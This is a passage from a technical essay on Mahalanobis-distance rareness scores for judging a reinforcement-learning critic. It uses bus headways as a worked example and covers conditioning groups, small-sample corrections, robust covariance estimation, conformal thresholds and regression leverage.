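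Normalising is non-linear, so changing the units of a single feature now changes the result. It also discards information that may matter. For headways, dividing by the vector's length keeps only the ratio between the two gaps. State B, with gaps of 450 and 420 seconds, has nearly the same ratio as a perfectly spaced bus, so Mahalanobis++ would rate it as more ordinary than A.

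## Which group of past states should a state be compared with?

The last two sections scored buses against past states at a single stop. An engineer could instead fit one Gaussian to the whole line, or a separate one to each combination of stop, hour and vehicle. The set of past states used as the reference is called the conditioning group. It determines both the mean and the covariance matrix, so the same headways can be ordinary under one choice of group and extreme under another.

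### Stops and directions

The bus study has one group of past states for each stop in each direction. The reason given in the first version of the paper is that the timetable fixes headways at the terminals, while disturbances accumulate along the route. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang kept this grouping in the later version to separate terminals from stops further along. In their simulator, a bus that finishes a trip waits at the terminal until it is assigned another from the timetable, so a late arrival does not necessarily delay the next departure.

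These groups don't account for the bus, the time period or the speed on the current stretch of road, which are also parts of the state. Passenger demand and average traffic speed in the simulator change every hour. A headway from the morning peak therefore gets its score from a Gaussian that also covers the quiet hours at that stop.

For its four simulated robots, the same paper used a global fit to all of a robot's observations. Instead of stops, a walking robot has phases, such as having one foot on the ground or both feet in the air, and a global fit mixes them.

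### What pooling does to the score

When an engineer pools several groups into one fit, the covariance matrix has two parts:

total covariance = average covariance within the groups + covariance of the group means.

Both parts weight each group by π_g, its share of all past states.

In an example with a single feature, the forward headway, terminals and mid-route stops are equally frequent and both average 360 seconds. The standard deviation is 15 seconds at terminals and 120 seconds at mid-route stops. The means are equal, so the second part is zero. The pooled variance is (225 + 14,400)/2 = 7,312.5, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 85.5 seconds.

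| State | d within its own group | d with a global fit |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal, headway 420 seconds | 4.0 | 0.70 |
| Mid-route, headway 600 seconds | 2.0 | 2.81 |

The ranking reverses. If headways are Gaussian, only about one terminal headway in 16,000 is as far from the terminal mean as 420 seconds, while about one mid-route headway in 22 is as far from the mid-route mean as 600 seconds. With the global fit, the terminal bus looks ordinary.

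Alarms based on the global fit would flag many ordinary mid-route headways and miss very unusual terminal departures. The 95% threshold for one feature, d = 1.96, corresponds to a deviation of 168 seconds, which about 16% of ordinary mid-route headways exceed. A terminal departure 150 seconds behind the timetable would not trigger an alarm, even though that delay is ten standard deviations at the terminal.

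Differences between group means cause another kind of error. Suppose a line runs every 300 seconds at peak times and every 600 seconds otherwise, with equal numbers of departures and a standard deviation of 40 seconds in both periods. The pooled variance is 1,600 + 150² = 24,100, so the pooled standard deviation is 155 seconds. A headway of 450 seconds equals the pooled mean, so its global d is zero, although it is 3.75 standard deviations from the mean of either period. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang's line runs every 360 seconds all day, so leaving out the time period probably causes less error for them than it would for a real operator.

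The smaller group is not necessarily the better reference for judging a critic, because a critic may be able to apply what it learned at one stop to another. In the bus study, one critic serves all stops. It represents each stop by a short list of learned numbers (11 if there are 22 stops) and combines these with the headways and the speed. It was trained on many headways of 420 seconds at mid-route stops. If a long gap has much the same consequences everywhere, the critic can use that experience at the terminal, and the grouped score of 4.0 is a false alarm. But a long gap at a terminal may mean that no vehicle was available, in which case the next departure could be late too. Mid-route experience would then be a poor guide, and the global score of 0.70 would make the state look more familiar than it is.

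### How rare is the group itself?

A grouped score measures how unusual a state is for its group. How unusual the state is overall also depends on the group. If g has a share π_g of past states and its features are Gaussian, the joint density p(x, g) satisfies

−2 log p(x, g) = d² + log|Σ_g| − 2 log π_g + constant,

where |Σ_g| is the determinant of the group's covariance matrix and the logarithms are natural. The rareness score keeps only d².

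Adding a temporary stop to the earlier example shows the effect of the other terms. Buses use this stop when a road is closed, and it accounts for 1% of past states. Terminals and mid-route stops account for 49.5% each. Headways at the temporary stop have the same mean and spread as those at mid-route stops.

| State | d² | log\|Σ_g\| | −2 log π_g | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal, 390 seconds | 4 | 5.4 | 1.4 | 10.8 |
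| Mid-route, 600 seconds | 4 | 9.6 | 1.4 | 15.0 |
| Temporary stop, 360 seconds | 0 | 9.6 | 9.2 | 18.8 |

The bus at the temporary stop has a rareness score of zero and the lowest joint density of the three.

The determinant term reflects how thinly a group's states are spread. With 1,000 past states in each of the two large groups, about 38 terminal headways should lie within five seconds of 390, but only four or five mid-route headways should lie within five seconds of 600. Both states have d = 2, but a critic that learns mostly from close neighbours has about eight times as many nearby examples for the terminal state. Changing the units adds the same constant to log|Σ_g| in every group, so it does not affect the ranking.

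The frequency term matters little in the bus study because nearly every bus serves every stop in its direction, so the groups are about the same size. It would matter a great deal if an engineer grouped states by vehicle in order to flag the thirteenth bus of the morning rush, which has little data of its own. The score would then compare that bus with its own few past trips, and ordinary headways would still give a low d. Only the term −2 log π_g would reflect how little of the critic's training data came from that bus.

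A group with no past states has no mean or covariance matrix, so the score cannot be computed. For a newly opened stop, the obvious fallback is the global fit, which has some support from Bayesian statistics. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) uses a model that always reserves some probability for an unseen group. An existing group with N_g states gets the weight N_g × p(x | group g), and a new group gets α × p(x), where α is a tunable constant. If the groups share one covariance matrix, p(x) is a Gaussian whose covariance is the covariance of the group means plus the covariance within groups. By the formula for pooling, this sum is the covariance of a global fit.

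The line with peak and off-peak periods shows how the weights work. If each period has 1,000 past states and α is 1, the probability of a new group is about 0.02% for a headway of 300 seconds and about 13% for 450 seconds, the value that the global fit scored as zero. Raising α to 10 increases the 13% to 59%, so the probability is useful for ranking states, but its size depends heavily on α.

One can also report the rarity of the circumstances separately. In their maritime study, Kim and colleagues judge a ship's behaviour relative to the weather and use the Mahalanobis distance only to score how rare the weather is. For Gaussian features the two quantities fit together exactly. If c is the context and b the behaviour, then

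d²(b, c) = d²(c) + d²(b given c).

The Cholesky calculation for state A is an example of this. It gave 1 for the forward headway and 1/9 for the backward headway given the forward one. A continuous variable such as road speed can serve as c without being divided into groups.

Kim and colleagues warn that context-aware models tend to raise false alarms in rare contexts, where the training data contain little normal behaviour. An earlier method, ROCOD, falls back on a global model in such cases, but Kim and colleagues object that this discounts context when it may matter most. Their own network mixes a representation that includes the context, in this case the weather, with one that does not. The rarer the weather, the more strongly the mixture favours one representation over the other.

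They tested it on artificial detours inserted into real ship tracks from the Bass Strait, off Australia. A detector without weather data raised false alarms on 12.0% of normal cases and had an F1 of 0.524 (F1 combines missed detours and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Adding the weather as an extra input gave 11.2% and 0.520. The full method reached 9.7% and 0.595. Without the rarity score, it reached 10.8% and 0.582, a small difference compared with the variation over 20 runs. How a detector used the weather data therefore made some difference, but the evidence that the rarity score helps is weak.

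### Groups chosen after the fact

Unlike a bus controller, which knows which stop a bus is at, a program looking at an unfamiliar image has no true class to look up. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Lee and colleagues therefore scored each image by its distance to the closest class mean. Zhang, Sun and colleagues applied the same rule to the action groups in their Atari study.

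For buses, scoring a state by its distance to the nearest group would discard the most useful information. A terminal headway of 420 seconds is four standard deviations from the terminal mean but only half a standard deviation from the mid-route mean, so its nearest-group score is 0.5.

Groups based on actions also depend on the agent's policy, so the same state can move from one group to another when training changes the policy. Holding times are continuous, so an engineer would first have to divide them into intervals. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* avoids both problems by not grouping its learned features by action.

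Zhang, Sun and colleagues assumed that the smallest d² follows a chi-squared distribution, but how far it departs from one depends on the gaps between the groups. The table shows the share of ordinary states whose smallest d² exceeds 3.84, for one Gaussian feature with the same standard deviation in every group. Under a chi-squared distribution, that share would be 5%.

| Gap between neighbouring means (standard deviations) | Two groups | Middle group of three |
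|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 2.5% | under 0.01% |
| 4 | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The assumption holds exactly if the groups coincide and nearly holds if they are far apart. It is less accurate at intermediate distances, because a state far from its own group's mean is often close to a neighbouring group's.

Anomalies can also go undetected when a state is scored by its distance from the nearest mean. Suppose two means are three standard deviations apart, and an attacker shifts a state four standard deviations from its own mean towards the other. The state is now one standard deviation from the other mean and raises no alarm. An engineer can restore the 5% false-alarm rate by setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of the smallest distances among held-out ordinary states. This lower threshold catches some anomalies that the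 chi-squared threshold would miss, but not this one, because its score is typical of ordinary states.

### One covariance matrix or many?

Lee and colleagues gave each class its own mean but used one covariance matrix, called a tied covariance, for all classes. It is the average within-group covariance from the pooling formula, without the part due to differences between means.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, explain the origin of the assumption that all classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix. Under this assumption, the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x is equal for every class and cancels out when one compares their probabilities. The remaining expression is linear in x, like the last layer of an ordinary neural classifier. But they consider the assumption implausible because such classifiers distinguish classes largely by the angle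 of the feature vector, so each class stretches away from the origin in its own direction.

Linderman and colleagues checked the assumption on 1,000 classes of photographs. The covariance matrices differed from class to class by more than sampling error could explain. Some classes had larger variances than average in nearly every dimension, and others had smaller ones.

Terminals and mid-route stops differ in the same way. Because their means are equal, the tied variance is the same as the pooled variance, 7,312.5, and using a tied covariance leaves the scores at 0.70 and 2.81. On the peak and off-peak line, only the means differ, so a tied covariance keeps the full benefit of grouping, and a headway of 450 seconds scores 3.75.

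Several methods compromise between using one covariance matrix for all groups and a separate one for each. Linderman and colleagues estimate a matrix for each group but pull it towards the average, with a strength learned from the data. An infinitely strong pull would give every group the same matrix, known as a tied covariance. They report improvements over existing methods, especially where classes differ in covariance and have few examples each, which is also where separate matrices are hardest to estimate.

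*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traced the uneven performance of Mahalanobis scores to large differences in the lengths of feature vectors. Removing those differences makes a shared matrix fit better, and doing so improved detection across 44 image models. For headways, where the vector's length is informative, an engineer could instead divide each deviation by the standard deviation at its own stop and share only the correlations. In the one-feature example, this restores the scores of 4.0 and 2.0.

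Kamoi and Kobayashi also ran the closest thing to a direct test of grouping. Using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, they measured how well different scores distinguished photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. They reported AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image is scored as more unusual than a random familiar one, so 50% is chance. Mahalanobis distance reached 93.92% both with one mean per class and with a global fit that ignored the classes. Euclidean distance from the mean reached 89.33%.

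This is because pooling mainly stretches the fit in directions where the class means differ, and it hardly changed the directions that revealed the unfamiliar images. The first nine of the network's 512 principal components were enough to classify the images with 94.1% accuracy, as good as all 512. The other 503 gave only 20.5% accuracy, but a grouped score computed from them alone detected house numbers with an AUROC of 94.05%.

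The two scores did not tie in every test. With a different CIFAR-10 network and kinds of unfamiliar image that the detector had not been tuned for, the grouped score was ahead by 96.5% to 92.9% on one set and 98.4% to 93.0% on another. With a network for 100 classes, the global fit was ahead by two to three points. These results give little reason to pool bus stops, because a headway score has two features instead of 512 and stops differ mainly in their spread.

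Visual inspection in factories is a closer parallel, because the position of a patch in an image is a known label, like a stop on a route. According to *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), a method called PaDiM fits a separate covariance matrix at each position. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* itself uses a single matrix to whiten all patches, then measures the distance to the nearest stored patches instead of to a mean. This score would flag an evenly spaced bus at a stop where buses nearly always arrive in pairs, because that bus is far from every other recorded bus.

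### Subtracting a global distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, introduced the relative Mahalanobis distance. For group g it is

relative distance = d_g² − d₀²,

where d_g uses the group's mean and a tied covariance, and d₀ uses the global fit. The score is the smallest value over all groups. Apart from a constant, the relative distance is −2 times the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the features are under the group's Gaussian and under the global one.

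In one test, Ren and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 photographs to a network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The two sets of images differed in the 120 directions of largest variance, but the many remaining directions added similar amounts to both sets' scores and hid the difference. Using the relative distance raised AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0%. For DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria, AUROC rose from 53.1%, which is close to guessing, to 69.0%.

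This seems to contradict Kamoi and Kobayashi, who found the useful signal in the low-variance directions. The test images probably explain the difference. House numbers differ from photographs of animals and vehicles in many ways that are irrelevant to telling animals from vehicles, while CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share most of those general properties. Subtracting the global distance helps when the low-variance directions contain only noise, but it can remove the evidence when they also contain signal. Relative distance also lost its advantage for some networks after further training on the task. For one of them, ordinary Mahalanobis distance reached 94.4% and relative distance 93.1%.

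The relative distance is useless for the terminals and mid-route stops if it is applied unchanged. The group means are equal and the tied covariance matches the global one, so d_g² − d₀² is zero for every headway, even an hour. With separate variances, the difference becomes 16 − 0.5 = 15.5 for the terminal bus and 4 − 7.9 = −3.9 for the mid-route bus, which restores the right order. The likelihood ratio then also needs the term log|Σ_g| − log|Σ₀|, because this term now varies between groups. Adding it gives 12.0 for the terminal bus and −3.2 for the mid-route bus.

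### A threshold for each group

Even when each group has its own mean and covariance matrix, a given d can be more common in one group than in another, because their distributions can differ in shape. Suppose terminal headways are Gaussian, while mid-route headways follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Then 1% of terminal headways have d above 2.58, compared with 2.6% of mid-route headways. Raising the mid-route threshold to 3.26 makes the rates equal.

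An engineer would not know the shape and would set each group's threshold from held-out states in that group. The conformal method that Zhang, Sun and colleagues added to their detector can work this way. To limit false alarms to a share ε, the engineer sorts the group's n held-out scores from lowest to highest and uses the score at position (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. This limit is guaranteed only if new ordinary states come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. For ε = 1%, each group also needs at least 99 held-out states, because with fewer the position is past the end of the list.

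Setting a separate threshold for each group can partly replace fitting each group separately. In the one-feature example, a global fit with a threshold of 0.34 for terminals and 2.75 for mid-route stops raises the same alarms as grouped scores with a threshold of 1.96. This works because both groups have the same mean, so the global fit ranks headways correctly within each group. With two headways, it fails if the correlation between them differs from stop to stop, because the global fit then ranks some pairs of headways in the wrong order, and changing the threshold doesn't change the ranking.

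Calibration equalises the rate of false alarms among ordinary states across stops, but the critic's errors may still be much larger at one stop than at another for states with the same percentile.

### Does grouping help to predict value error?

No published experiment appears to vary the groups and measure how well the resulting scores predict value-estimation error. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang used grouped scores for buses and global scores for robots, but did not report both kinds of score for the same task. The image studies vary the groups but measure only whether a score separates familiar from unfamiliar images.

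The missing experiment would take little computation, since the score plays no part in training. One could take the recorded states and errors of a trained critic and score the states again under each choice of groups. The comparison would need some care, because a global score can appear to predict error merely by distinguishing one stop from another.

Suppose the average absolute error is 100 points for every terminal state and 300 for every mid-route state, whatever the headway, so that headway doesn't predict the error at any given stop. With the global fit from the earlier example, states with d below 0.5 are mostly terminal states and have an average error of about 144, while states with d above 1 are almost all mid-route and average 300. A plot of error against the global d would therefore rise steeply. With grouped scores, the two kinds of stop are equally common at every level of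 d, so the plot would be flat at 200.

The global score identifies the worse estimates here, but a list of average errors by stop would identify them better. We would need to compare scores with errors within each stop to learn whether unusual headways help predict errors beyond these averages.

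## How much data does each group need?

Splitting a group makes its states more alike but leaves fewer of them to estimate the mean and covariance matrix. If a stop has 130 departures a day in each direction, splitting them by hour of service leaves only ten a day in each group. A simulator can supply far more. A full buffer of a million transitions gives each of the bus line's 44 groups about 23,000 states. Splitting those groups by hour leaves 1,750 states in each, and splitting them again among a fleet of, say, 40 buses leaves 44 states in each.

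Whether 44 is enough depends on the number of features. With p features, each group needs p means and p(p + 1)/2 variances and covariances. That makes 5 numbers for two headways, 1,325 for 50 features and 131,840 for the 512 outputs of a typical image network.

A group needs more states than features, because otherwise its covariance matrix has no inverse. For example, if the two features are forward and backward headway, a group of two past states lies on a single line. The estimated variance perpendicular to that line is zero, so any new state off the line would have an infinite score.

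### What a small sample does to the score

Even when the inverse exists, it is too large on average. Suppose the true variance of a feature is 100, and half of all samples give an estimate of 50 while the other half give 150. The estimates average 100, as they should, but their reciprocals average 0.0133 instead of 0.01. For Gaussian data, Mattera (2026), in *Covariance shrinkage for cosmological inference with Sellentin–Heavens-type likelihoods*, gives the general factor as

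(n − 1)/(n − p − 2),

where n is the number of states and must exceed p + 2. The factor is 1.19 for 20 states with two features, and 7.4 for 60 states with 50 features.

Dividing the inverse of the sample covariance by this factor gives the only unbiased estimate of the true inverse, according to *Putting the Precision in Precision Cosmology* (2012). The correction makes groups of different sizes more comparable, but it doesn't change how states rank within a group, because it multiplies all their d² values by the same number.

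Thresholds need a correction too. If a group is Gaussian and its mean and covariance are estimates, d² for a new state no longer follows a chi-squared distribution. It follows

p(n² − 1)/(n(n − p)) × F,

where F has an F distribution with p and n − p degrees of freedom. *Chapter 7 Multivariate Control Charts*, from a textbook on quality control in factories, uses this law to set alarm limits for new measurements. With two features, the probability that an ordinary new state exceeds a threshold t for d² has a simple form:

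P(d² > t) = (1 + nt/(n² − 1))^(−(n − 2)/2).

As n grows, this approaches the earlier formula, exp(−t/2).

| States in the group (n) | Correct 95% threshold for d² | Correct 95% threshold for d | False alarms with d² = 5.99 as the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30.6 | 5.53 | 30% |
| 10 | 11.0 | 3.32 | 15% |
| 20 | 7.88 | 2.81 | 9.4% |
| 50 | 6.64 | 2.58 | 6.6% |
| 100 | 6.30 | 2.51 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 6.02 | 2.45 | 5.1% |

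A d² of 10 stood out clearly at the example stop, but with ten states it is below the correct threshold. The rates in the table are averages over all the samples a group might contain, so one group of ten can have a much higher false-alarm rate than another, depending on which ten states it got.

An engineer will not detect a poor estimate by testing it on the states used to fit it, because their average d² is always p(n − 1)/n. For 60 states with 50 features, that is 49, whereas new ordinary states average 375. No state in the fitting data can have a d² above (n − 1)²/n, which is 8.1 for a group of ten. The textbook chapter therefore gives a separate formula for these states, based on the beta distribution. For ten states with two features, it puts the 95% threshold for d² at 4.7, compared with 11.0 for new states.

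*A Bayesian Nonparametric Test for Assessing Multivariate Normality* (2019) gives the rule of thumb that d² behaves like a chi-squared variable once n and n − p both exceed 30. But the rule applies to states in the sample, not new ones. A group of 100 states with 50 features satisfies it, yet new ordinary states would have an average d² of 104, about twice the chi-squared mean of 50. Similar overfitting may occur in robotics. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), Mahalanobis distance detected unfamiliar conditions with 100% accuracy at every threshold but was prone to overfitting the calibration set.

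### Correlated states

These formulas assume independent states, but successive states in a run are not independent. Suppose a robot records a joint angle so often that successive readings have a correlation of 0.99, and the correlation is multiplied by 0.99 for each further step between readings. Then 10,000 readings determine the mean only as precisely as about 50 independent readings would, and the variance as precisely as about 100.

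Consecutive states at a bus stop overlap because the gap behind one bus is the gap ahead of the next. A wet morning or a burst water main can also affect dozens of departures in a row. An engineer with 500 departures from four days therefore has reason to worry about the small number of days. Spreading the same number of states over more days improves the fit, but recording a robot's joint angle twice as often adds almost nothing to it.

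### Outliers that hide themselves

Suppose GPS failures give a tenth of a group's forward headways the same false value of 1,260 seconds. The rest have a mean of 360 and a standard deviation of 90, so the false readings are ten standard deviations from the ordinary mean. But they pull the group's mean up to 450 and its standard deviation up to 283, so the false readings get a d of only 2.86. A real gap of 720 seconds, which would score 4 without the false readings, scores 0.95.

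If a share ε of the states has the same false value, their Mahalanobis distance d cannot exceed √((1 − ε)/ε), which is 3 for a tenth of the states and 2 for a fifth. A more extreme false value would therefore hardly increase d.

Statisticians call this masking. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) gives an example using measurements of 13 constituents in 59 Italian wines. Mahalanobis distance flags none of the wines when it is computed from the ordinary mean and covariance matrix, but seven clearly stand out when it is computed from robust estimates.

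The simplest remedy is to remove the flagged states and fit again. In the textbook chapter's example, two of 20 batches exceed the limit at first, and a third exceeds it after the fit is repeated without them. The chapter recommends investigating why each batch exceeded the limit. But if masking hides every outlier from the first fit, as it did with the wines, there are no flagged states to remove.

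The minimum covariance determinant estimator (MCD), which Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried in their Atari study, avoids this by looking for the h states whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. Checking every subset is impossible in practice, since there are about 2.4 × 10²³ ways to choose 75 states from 100. The usual algorithm starts from a few random states and computes their mean and covariance matrix. It then keeps the h states closest to that mean by Mahalanobis distance, recomputes the mean and matrix, and repeats. The determinant never increases from one step to the next, but it may settle above its lowest possible value, so the algorithm tries many starting points. A correction factor then enlarges the matrix to make up for the missing outer states.

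On clean data, this protection makes the estimates less precise. Hubert and colleagues report that with two Gaussian features and half the states in the subset, the estimated variances have an efficiency of 6%, so 100 states give roughly the precision that six would give without the protection. Keeping three quarters of the states raises the efficiency to 26%. Starting with half, then readmitting every state below the 97.5% chi-squared threshold and recomputing, raises it to 45.5%. Hubert and colleagues also recommend more than five states per feature.

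The size of the subset can depend on the data. Li and Jin (2026), in *Initial Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation*, enlarge the subset step by step and record the distance of the nearest state outside it. This distance tends to rise until outliers enter the subset, then fall because they inflate the covariance matrix. They stop at the first clear peak. On sensor data from a water-circulation rig, the peak came when the subset held nearly all the states if the rig was running normally, and earlier if its rotor was unbalanced.

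Etherington (2021), in *Mahalanobis distances for ecological niche modelling and outlier detection*, compared the estimators on simulated sightings of an imaginary species. The ordinary covariance matrix did better on clean samples of fewer than about 50 sightings, and MCD did better when some sightings were false. But MCD can also discard genuine sightings from places that few people visit, so Etherington recommends fitting it to a small subset of the sightings if errors are the main worry and a large subset if uneven sampling is.

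In a replay buffer, MCD can likewise exclude real bunching after an accident as if it were a sensor fault, even though the critic trained on that event and may have learned from it. If the logs identify the faults, deleting those records is safer than relying on MCD to separate them from real events.

### Steadier covariance matrices

A ridge, a small constant λ added to the diagonal of Σ, makes any covariance matrix invertible. But ten states with 50 features have no variation in 41 directions, so the engineer's choice of λ alone determines how much a deviation in those directions counts.

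Shrinkage replaces the sample covariance matrix S with

αS + (1 − α)τI,

where τ is the average variance of the features, I is the identity matrix, and α is between 0 and 1. Small samples tend to exaggerate the differences between the long and short axes of the data, and shrinkage reduces them by pulling all the eigenvalues towards their average. In Mattera's simulations, this made the matrices much more stable to invert. Mattera also averages the results over a range of plausible values of α instead of settling on one.

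The drawback is that shrinkage biases the covariance estimate towards uncorrelated features with equal variances. If an engineer first standardises the headways at the example stop, setting α = 0.9 lowers B's d from 3.16 to 2.67 and raises A's from 1.05 to 1.08. With thousands of states, that would discard good information about the correlation, but with only ten, the correlation may be so uncertain that the bias is worth accepting.

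Partial pooling pulls a group towards the other groups instead. A simple version is

(n S_g + κ S_pooled)/(n + κ),

where S_g is the group's own covariance matrix, S_pooled is the average within-group matrix, and κ sets how many states the pooled matrix is worth. This is a simpler relative of the method by Linderman and colleagues.

Partial pooling works well if the groups are similar. In the earlier one-feature example, the standard deviation is 15 seconds at terminals and 120 seconds at mid-route stops. Suppose a new terminal has ten past states with the usual terminal spread. With κ = 10, its standard deviation becomes 61 seconds, and a headway of 420 seconds scores 0.98 instead of 4.0. After 1,000 states, the score rises to 3.5. Pooling the new terminal only with other terminals would avoid most of this error. Similarly, an engineer who splits a stop's data by hour could pull each hour's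 covariance matrix towards the stop's all-day matrix.

Using fewer features also helps. Ten principal components require 65 numbers per group, compared with 131,840 for all 512 features, and the engineer can compute the components from all groups together. However, discarding the other components may remove the signal, as the house-number test showed. Keeping all the features but ignoring their correlations requires only 1,024 numbers per group, but it confuses states like A and B.

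### Thresholds that don't assume a Gaussian

The corrected thresholds above assume Gaussian features. Without that assumption, only the earlier bound of p/c applies, and *Image Anomalies* (2018) notes that no tighter bound holds for every distribution. To guarantee at most 5% false alarms with two features, the threshold for d² would have to be 40 (d ≈ 6.3), which few unusual buses would reach.

Conformal thresholds are much less strict because they use the scores of held-out ordinary states. *Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gives the calculation for a new state as

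(1 + number of held-out scores at least as high) / (1 + number of held-out states).

If three of 200 held-out buses at a stop score at least as high as the new one, the result is 4/201, or 2%. An ordinary new state is equally likely to have any rank among the 201, so an alarm set to go off at 5% or less will flag at most 5% of ordinary states. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) presents this as a way to know how often a given threshold will flag normal cases by mistake, which raw scores don't show.

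The guarantee holds even when the covariance matrix is poorly estimated. For the group of 60 states with 50 features, the conformal threshold for d² would be about 790 if the features were Gaussian, instead of the chi-squared value of 67.5. This would correct the false-alarm rate, but the ranking of states would be as noisy as before, and moderately unusual states would still be hard to detect.

Held-out states can't be used in the fit, so a group of 40 states might have only 20 for its covariance matrix and 20 for its threshold. The threshold's guarantee also fails if the held-out states are more like the fitting data than new states will be. For example, a held-out departure from the same disrupted morning as the fitting data will look more familiar than one from next week. Holding out whole days makes the test more realistic.

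### Skewed and two-peaked groups

Headways cannot fall below zero but can be very long. Suppose buses at one stop arrive at random, so that headways follow an exponential distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 360 seconds. About 5.2% of headways then have d above 1.96, close to the 5% for a Gaussian, but all of them are long. A ten-second headway has a d of 0.97, well below the threshold, even though only 2.7% of headways are that short.

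Taking logarithms before scoring raises the score of the ten-second gap to 2.34, but it also lowers the score of a 24-minute gap from 3.0 to 1.53, even though only 1.8% of headways are longer than that. A transformation that improves the scores in one tail can make them worse in the other, so it makes sense to plot the scores of known short and long gaps before adopting one.

Mahalanobis distance works worse for groups with two peaks, because their mean may be a rare state. For example, at a stop where buses nearly always arrive in pairs, an evenly spaced bus is rare but has a distance of zero.

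*Generalized chi-squared detector for LTI systems with non-Gaussian noise* (2019) derives the true false-alarm rate when a single mean and covariance matrix describe a mixture of Gaussians. An engineer can use this rate to correct the threshold, but an evenly spaced bus would still score zero. Fitting a separate Gaussian to each peak fixes the score. If each headway varies independently around its peak with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, the evenly spaced bus has a d of 14.1 from either mean. But using two Gaussians more than doubles the number of parameters, leaves about half the states for each peak, and requires someone to decide how many peaks there are.

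A nearest-neighbour score avoids that decision by measuring the distance to, say, the tenth-closest past state. A kernel density score sums small bumps centred on every past state, and a low total means the state is unusual. Both would flag the evenly spaced bus. They need the stored states instead of five numbers per group, and someone must still choose the units or a covariance matrix for measuring distance. If a single accident left 50 nearly identical states in the buffer, a similar state would also appear well supported, unless the neighbours had to come from different days.

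These scores also need far more data as features are added. If two features are spread evenly over their ranges, a box covering a tenth of each range contains 1% of the states, but with ten features it contains only one in ten billion. Mittag and colleagues list this decline and the dependence on the width of the bumps as main limitations of their kernel density detector. For their Mahalanobis detector, they list errors in the covariance matrix and the assumption of a roughly elliptical cloud.

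### When the reference states change

As a bus policy improves during training, headways become more even, so the late states are distributed differently from the early ones. Suppose the standard deviation of headways at a stop falls from 120 seconds to 60 while the mean stays at 360. A headway of 540 seconds then has a d of 1.5 relative to the early states and 3.0 relative to the late ones. If the mean and variance are fitted to equal numbers of early and late states, d is 1.9.

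The right score depends on its purpose. To judge the critic, the fit should cover the states the critic trained on, including early ones the buffer has overwritten, because they may still influence the critic's weights. To detect abnormal service today, the fit should cover recent states under the current policy. A week of data contains about 910 departures per stop and direction, or 70 in each group if the engineer also splits them by hour. A longer window would reduce the sampling error but include more states from older policies.

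After training ends, the engineer still has to choose between a fixed fit and a rolling one. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses a fixed conformal threshold, so alarms become more frequent when a system's typical behaviour changes, which the paper counts as an advantage. However, the promised false-alarm rate no longer holds for the new behaviour.

A rolling fit adapts to change, but it can also hide a slow decline. Suppose a growing shortage of drivers lengthens the average headway by five seconds a week while the standard deviation stays at 90 seconds. After a year, an average bus has a d of 2.9 relative to the original fit, but only about 0.1 relative to a fit that covers the last four weeks. Reports of a rareness score should therefore give the dates of the past states and say whether the window moves.

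## Why would a distant state have a badly estimated value?

A critic estimates a state's value from the outcomes of other states, and a state far from the mean has few such states nearby. In linear regression, an exact formula relates the distance d to the uncertainty of the estimate. For a neural network, the relationship is looser and can fail in several ways.

### Linear regression within one group

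Suppose an engineer wants to predict returns at one stop from the two headways. Linear regression predicts a + bᵀ(x − μ), where the intercept a and slopes b minimise the squared errors over n past states. Assume the expected return is linear in the headways and individual returns scatter around it independently with variance σ².

Because the formula measures headways from their mean, the best intercept is the average return, which has a variance of σ²/n. The slopes have the covariance matrix σ²Σ⁻¹/(n − 1), and their errors are uncorrelated with the error in the intercept. The variance of the predicted value at x is therefore

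σ²/n + σ²(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)/(n − 1) = σ² × [1/n + d²/(n − 1)].

The expression in square brackets is called the leverage. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, proves the identity for the states used in the fit, and the same algebra applies to new ones. Here Σ is the sample covariance matrix, so the identity is exact even in a small group.

The regression needs an intercept for the standard error of the estimated value to grow with Mahalanobis distance. For example, if the state is a single headway with a mean of 360 seconds and a standard deviation of 90, a headway of 30 seconds has a Mahalanobis distance of 3.7. A regression without an intercept forces the estimated value to be zero at a headway of zero, so the standard error at 30 seconds is only a twelfth of the standard error at the mean.

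The derivation also shows why Mahalanobis distance is the right distance to use here. At the example stop, past headways vary 3.3 times as much along the long axis of the cloud as along the short one, so the data determine the slope along the short axis 3.3 times less precisely. States A and B are equally far from the mean in seconds, but B's deviation is mostly along the short axis. With 50 past states and a σ of 300 points, the standard error of the estimated value is 62 points for A and 142 for B.

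The table gives the standard error in points for other distances and group sizes, again with a σ of 300.

| Past states (n) | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 3 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42 | 60 | 135 | 218 |
| 500 | 13 | 19 | 42 | 68 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 6 | 13 | 22 |

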